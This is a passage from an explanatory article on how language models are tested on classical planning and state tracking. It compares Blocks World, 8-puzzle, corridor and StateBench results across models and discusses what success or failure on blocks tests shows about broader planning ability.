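In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner found the moves, but adding the planner helped little. Only 7 of the 320 runs produced a file with a syntax error, but many files described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one given.

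Twenty-five moves is not a general limit on how far a language model can plan. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, the larger relative of GPT-5-mini, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions in an elevator domain. Long plans in such domains may be easier to write than plans for long corridors, because the names in each action help the model keep track of where it is in the plan, while the squares of a corridor all look the same. Monti and colleagues warn that success or failure on their corridors may not carry over to richer problems, and they treat the test mainly as a sanity check.

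### Sliding tiles

Schepanowski and Ling chose the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves.

Their 50 puzzles were too hard for most of the models. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% with plain instructions and 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with plain instructions, but it solved 28 of the 45 blocks problems in the 2026 comparison, some of which had hundreds of blocks.

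A block that is in place never has to move again, but a player of the 8-puzzle often has to disturb tiles that are already right in order to place the last ones, so nothing as simple as the table-first method works there. The number of possible positions doesn't explain the difference, since the 8-puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions and eight blocks have 394,353 arrangements. Reversibility doesn't explain it either, since a player can slide any tile back.

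When a model failed, the researchers let it continue from its last good position for up to three more attempts. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when they also told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. Its successful runs took 24 minutes on average.

In a final experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and none solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of weak planning even when a model is told which moves are legal. But the setup also made the task harder, because at each turn the model received the current board and its previous move, and not the earlier positions it had to avoid. A good planner would still have made steady progress, but the models could not check whether they were repeating positions.

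### Following thousands of changes

Carrying out a plan in one's head requires keeping track of what has changed. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026) tests this ability over long documents. Following a mystery novel takes the same ability, since the reader has to remember who was last given the knife. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes four kinds of change:

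| Kind of change | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x is 4 and stays 4 | Find the value |
| Overwriting | x is 4, and later x is 2 | Find the latest value |
| Running totals | x goes up by 5 | Add up all the changes |
| Swaps | x and y exchange values | Follow each value from place to place |

The researchers tested four models from 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on fixed values and overwriting, but they did no better than guessing on running totals and swaps once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

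Following a blocks plan only requires overwriting old facts with new ones. Whether B is clear after a thousand legal actions depends only on the last action with clear(B) on its add list or delete list, or on the start state if there is no such action. The same is true of any problem in the STRIPS language, because each action's lists are fixed. A model could therefore follow very long blocks plans and still fail to track a bank balance, which depends on every deposit and withdrawal.

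The researchers also examined short Python programs from a test of code understanding and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final result. Almost every step mattered in some programs, as it does with running totals and swaps, but very few did in others.

### Does a blocks score predict other scores?

The most direct evidence comes from models that took a blocks test and other planning tests under the same conditions. Corrêa and colleagues' results allow this comparison for problems with ordinary names:

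| Model | Blocks problems solved (of 45) | Problems solved in seven other domains (of 315) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 211 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 198 |

Blocks scores clearly separate weak models from strong ones but are less useful for ranking the strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven more blocks problems than GPT-5 but 51 fewer of the other problems. In the first round of tests, the two models had tied at 21 blocks problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 50 fewer of the others.

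Small blocks problems can be even more misleading. o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's standard blocks problems, but Monti and colleagues cite a success rate of about 10–12% for it on Sokoban. The Sokoban puzzles may have been harder in other ways too, but nobody could have predicted this result from the blocks score.

A blocks score can also understate how well a model does practical work. In the tests by Valmeekam et al., o1-mini solved 57% of the standard blocks problems but 94% of a set of calendar scheduling tasks, which are closer to what people ask of an assistant. However, o1-mini is a 2024 model, and realistic tasks are not always hard.

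The correlations between scores on *LEAPS* (2026), a test of state tracking and pattern learning over long texts, also suggest several distinct abilities rather than a single one. If the same is true of planning, tests in one domain cannot substitute for tests in the others.

### What failure and success can show

One view is that the blocks test is informative only when a model fails it. The rules are short and complete, so a model that can't follow them is unlikely to solve a messier problem, but a model that succeeds may only have learned a set procedure. Schepanowski and Ling make a similar argument about the 8-puzzle. They warn that a model that loses track of a simple board may do the same in robotics, trading or logistics, and may report success without detecting its error.

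Failure in the Blocks World is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a token limit, an unfamiliar format or a scoring rule can cause it, as R1's results on *ACPBench Hard* probably show. Even a real failure may not carry over to other tasks, as the calendar tasks show. But a real failure does refute the claim that the model can reliably carry out any short set of explicit rules by itself, which matters to anyone planning to rely on the model without a validator.

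Success on the blocks alone does warrant suspicion. Corrêa and colleagues read what Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering and found that it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers. Its success on large problems shows that it can carry out a known method accurately for hundreds of steps, but not that it could devise one.

Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless argue that strong results across varied domains are a sign of real reasoning, and their renamed problems are the best support for this. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still regularly recognized four of the eight domains, including the Blocks World, but never the other four. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had depended on recalling familiar domains, the drop should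 have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognize.

This is good evidence that the model can work from unfamiliar rules, and a blocks test could not have provided it. All eight domains still have complete information and actions with fixed outcomes, so the evidence applies to classical planning and not to problems like the cake delivery.
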